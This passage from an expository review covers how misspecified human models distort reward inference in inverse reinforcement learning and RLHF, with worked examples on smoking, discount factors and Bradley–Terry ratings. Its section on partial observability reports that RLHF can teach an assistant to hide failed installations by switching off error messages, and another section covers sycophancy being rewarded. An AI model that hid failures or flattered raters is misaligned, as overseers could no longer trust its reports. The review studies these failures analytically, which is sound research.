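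They also simulated drivers merging into traffic. A driver who plans far ahead merges in the same way whether or not they care about speed, so the machine can't learn from the merge whether they do. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed tries to overtake by going off the road, while one who cares less merges normally. With four possible reward functions, the machine gained about half of the information it was missing from drivers who planned three steps ahead, and almost none from those who planned seven steps ahead. Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones for much the same reason, since behaviour is informative only if it changes when the rewards change.

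The machine did far worse when it treated people with other biases as Boltzmann-rational. Chan and colleagues scored it by −ln(probability it gave to the true reward function), so lower is better. With 64 possible reward functions, a machine that has learned nothing gives each a probability of 1/64 and scores 4.16. One that strongly favours a wrong function and gives the true one a probability of 1/1000 scores 6.91. In some of their tests, the machine would have scored better by ignoring the behaviour than by assuming Boltzmann rationality. The harm from this wrong assumption was much larger than the differences between one correctly modelled bias and another.

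An approximate model was often good enough. In many cases, a machine that knew the type of bias but misjudged its strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. A machine that confused two forms of short-sightedness, planning only a few steps ahead and discounting the future steeply, also did better than the Boltzmann one. In the smoker's case, though, the type of bias is itself in dispute.

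Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that robots can learn more from them. They did not test the idea on people.

### A tiny bias and a reassuring bound

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Under certain conditions, however, a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the reward.

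Their counterexample involves someone who can choose any number between 0 and 1, like a setting on a heating dial. An unknown number, θ, describes the person's preference, from cold (θ near 0) to warm (θ near 1). The machine assumes Boltzmann rationality, and the person fits that model with one exception. If they like the cold, they are a billion times likelier than the model predicts to choose a setting within a tiny range next to 1. If this range is a trillionth of the dial wide, they still choose a setting in it less than once in a thousand tries, so the model is almost exactly right. But if the machine observes only one choice by a person who likes the cold, and that choice is 1, it will infer that they like warmth, and its estimate of θ will be off by nearly 1.

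Hong and colleagues proved that such a bias exists for any environment with continuous actions, any set of observations and any assumed model. The squared error in the inferred reward can exceed half of the largest possible value, no matter how close the person's behaviour must stay to the model. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to affect exactly the actions the machine happens to observe.

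Their positive result needs a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Plot the logarithm of the probability that a person takes some action against θ. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least an amount c, so it can have only one peak. Hong and colleagues explain the idea with ice cream: if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. They also assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best. Then

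average of (inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2/c) × model error,

where the model error is the average *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it compares the person's real choices with the model's predictions, in the situations the person gets into. If c is 2 and the model error is 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.01, which means a typical error of about 0.1. To guarantee half that typical error, a designer has to cut the model error to a quarter.

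Hong and colleagues then bounded the model error for particular biases. For a mistaken discount factor, the bound is proportional to the size of the mistake, but it can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of up to 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.92, the bound is 10, which guarantees little about θ.

In simulations, the error in the inferred reward was usually small when the error in the human model was small. The simulated people were short-sighted, misjudged how the world worked or were still learning the task. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then shifted the machine's model of the player in steps from near-perfect play towards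 this program. At each step, the machine's estimate of the pad's position improved.

This is encouraging for tasks like landing a spacecraft. But the machine had to infer only one number, and the researchers knew where the pad was. They also moved the model straight towards a copy of the players' behaviour. A designer trying to improve a model of the smoker doesn't know which changes would make it more accurate.

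### When nearly right is not enough

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out exactly how a person can differ from the machine's model without causing the machine to infer a reward function with the wrong best policies.

A machine that assumes perfect rationality treats the actions it sees as exactly the best ones, so it draws the wrong conclusions if the person behaves in any other way. A machine that assumes Boltzmann rationality will still find the best policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, however they distribute their mistakes. To rank all the other policies correctly too, it can be wrong only about the rationality coefficient β, which must be positive.

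Neither guarantee covers the smoker if he would be better off abstaining, because smoking is what he does most often.

None of the standard models is robust to errors in the discount factor or the *dynamics* (the probabilities of each action's outcomes). *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that any error in either, however small, can produce a distance of at least 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions. On this measure, introduced in the last section, two functions at a distance of 0.5 are almost unrelated, and two at a distance of 1 rank all policies in opposite orders. The result overturned Skalse and Abate's 2023 presumption that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking of policies.

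A small error in the human model can reverse a machine's advice. Suppose that giving up smoking brings a man discomfort worth −89 this month and a benefit worth 100 next month, while continuing to smoke is worth 0. If his discount factor is 0.9, giving up is worth −89 + 0.9 × 100 = 1. A machine is given the correct value for the discomfort but assumes a discount factor of 0.92. To fit the same behaviour, it infers a benefit of about 97.8, because −89 + 0.92 × 97.8 is also about 1. If a designer later corrects the discount factor but keeps the inferred benefit, giving up is worth −89 + 0.9 × 97.8, or about −1, and the machine advises him to go on smoking.

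The reversal happens because a large cost nearly cancels a large benefit at a different time. If the cost were 899 and the benefit 1,000, an error of 0.002 in the discount factor would be enough to cause it. A small error in the dynamics can also cause a reversal when an unlikely gain nearly cancels a likely loss. Decisions about quitting, saving and studying often have this form. Skalse and Abate note that researchers' estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

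Skalse and Abate also proved that small errors in the observed behaviour can lead to badly wrong conclusions about what someone wants. With β = 1, a man who values smoking 0.02 more than abstaining smokes on 50.5 per cent of evenings, and one who values it 0.02 less smokes on 49.5 per cent. The two men behave almost identically despite having opposite preferences, so a small error in the observations can reverse the preference inferred from them. Requiring the rewards to be larger overall doesn't remove the problem, because most of their size can come from loans of reward that cancel out, as in the tobacconist example.

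### Why the two verdicts differ

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues' measure of error. A machine that confused the two nearly indifferent smokers would have made only a tiny error on Hong and colleagues' measure, since the squared distance between 0.02 and −0.02 is 0.0016, but the largest possible error on Skalse and Abate's. The theorems do not contradict each other, because they concern different quantities.

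| | Hong and colleagues' bound | Skalse and Abate's sensitivity results |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the inferred reward | Distance between the numbers | Difference in how the reward functions rank policies |
| Reward functions considered | One fits best, and the policies are log-concave | In general, all of them |
| Kind of guarantee | On average over possible data | In the worst case |

Ranking is closer to what matters for a machine that will choose a policy using the inferred reward. Reversing a preference of 0.02 does little harm if the man hardly cares either way, but nearly random choices can also mean that β is low. Someone who picks pension plans almost at random may have a great deal at stake, and we can't tell from their choices alone whether they care little or β is low.

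Skalse and Abate's results cover even reward functions that nobody is likely to have. A designer who could rule those out might avoid the worst cases, but only if the person's true reward function was not ruled out too. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this, and also that an analysis using probabilities instead of worst cases might be less pessimistic.

The conditions for the reassuring bound often don't hold for real people. The last section showed that several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, even with a perfect human model. Log-concavity can also fail when people act sensibly. Hong and colleagues give an example on a three-by-three grid, where moving up is the best action when a reward is low or high but not when it is in between.

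Evans and colleagues' walker, who foresees giving in to doughnuts, could behave in the same way. If doughnuts hardly tempt the walker, the short route past the shop is fine. If they are tempting enough to be a risk, the long way round is better. If the walker values doughnuts enough to want one on reflection, the short route is best again. The probability of taking the short route would then fall and rise again as doughnuts become more rewarding. Anyone who manages their own temptations may therefore violate the condition, and such people's behaviour is the most likely to conflict with their goals.

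### Raters who see only part of what happened

Developers who use RLHF usually assume that raters can see everything the machine does. *When Your AI Deceives You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when raters see only part of its behaviour and have to guess the rest. The paper models raters as Boltzmann-rational, but they base their comparisons on what they believe happened.

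In one example, an AI assistant has installed some drivers and may try to install another program. The rater sees only a log file. If the installation fails, the log shows an error, unless the assistant has switched off error messages. A visible failure is worth −5 to the rater. Suppose a hidden failure is worth −10, because nobody will know to fix it, and not trying is worth 0. Suppose also that a rater who sees nothing in the log about the program thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a hidden failure.

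| What happened | What it is really worth | What the log shows | What the rater thinks it is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installation failed | −5 | An error | −5 |
| The installation failed and the assistant hid it | −10 | Nothing | −2 |
| The assistant didn't try | 0 | Nothing | −2 |

Training on these ratings rewards the assistant for hiding failures. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which a policy looks at least as good as another but raters overestimate it more. In this example, training stops rewarding hidden failures once the rater's suspicion passes 50 per cent. But the rater then also marks down an assistant that rightly didn't try, because its log is empty too. The assistant may therefore attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it is hiding nothing.

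This is *overjustification*, in which a machine gives up something of real value to avoid looking worse than it is. In another example, the assistant prints a long log that the user doesn't want, to prove that an installation worked. Lang and colleagues proved that any suboptimal policy produced by standard RLHF must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, provided that what happens fully determines what the raters see.

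A machine with a correct model of what raters see and believe can sometimes avoid these problems. In the example with the long log, it could recover the true value of every outcome, and small errors in its model of the raters' beliefs would cause only proportionally small errors in the values it infers. In the example with hidden failures, even a perfect model of the raters is not enough. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not error messages were on, so the machine can learn only an average of the two cases from the ratings. It could wrongly infer that succeeding with the messages off is especially valuable, and learn to switch them off.

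### Raters who don't fit one formula

RLHF for language models usually relies on the Boltzmann formula for two options, which statisticians call the *Bradley–Terry model*. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it as a standard assumption but note that real ratings are noisy, subjective and different from person to person.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two ways raters violate the assumed model of their choices. Their preferences can form a cycle, for example when accuracy decides one comparison, style another and length a third, and then no reward function can reproduce all their choices. Raters can also disagree with one another in ways that comparisons of two answers cannot reveal. Suppose half the raters in one group rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In a second group, half rank them B, A, C and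 half C, A, B. Both groups split evenly on every pair, but everyone's second choice is B in the first group and A in the second, so a developer looking for a compromise should choose differently for each. The review cites a proof that identifying such groups requires rankings of at least three answers.

A wrong formula can also distort what training rewards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four answers, two of which have some trait, such as flattery. The average of the raters' log-odds favours the answers with the trait, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward gives them a lower average score than the others. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the answers with the trait lose three of their four comparisons with the others, and the average log-odds favours them only because one of them wins the fourth comparison 98 per cent of the time. If we average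 the chances of winning instead, they win about 48 per cent of the time, which is consistent with their lower reward. When raters don't fit the formula, which answers they prefer overall can depend on how we average their choices.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) considers how many random comparisons a developer needs to rank n answers. The number grows roughly as n log n if raters follow Bradley–Terry exactly, but roughly as n² if they depart from it at all. For 1,000 answers, that is about 7,000 comparisons versus 1,000,000, ignoring other factors. As in Hong and colleagues' negative result, the proof allows the departures to take the most harmful form. Oddly, the full formula also gives a higher number for a smaller departure, so it is a poor guide to how many extra comparisons a developer needs when the model is slightly wrong.

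Developers already have a partial defence. During training, they usually subtract a penalty that grows as the language model's answers move away from those it gave before:

objective = average inferred reward − τ × KL divergence from the original model.

Liu and colleagues explain that this discourages the model from exploiting flaws in the inferred reward. A large τ limits the damage a wrong reward can do, but also how much the model can learn from a correct one. To set τ well, developers need some idea of how wrong the inferred reward is, which they cannot fully determine from the ratings they used to infer it.
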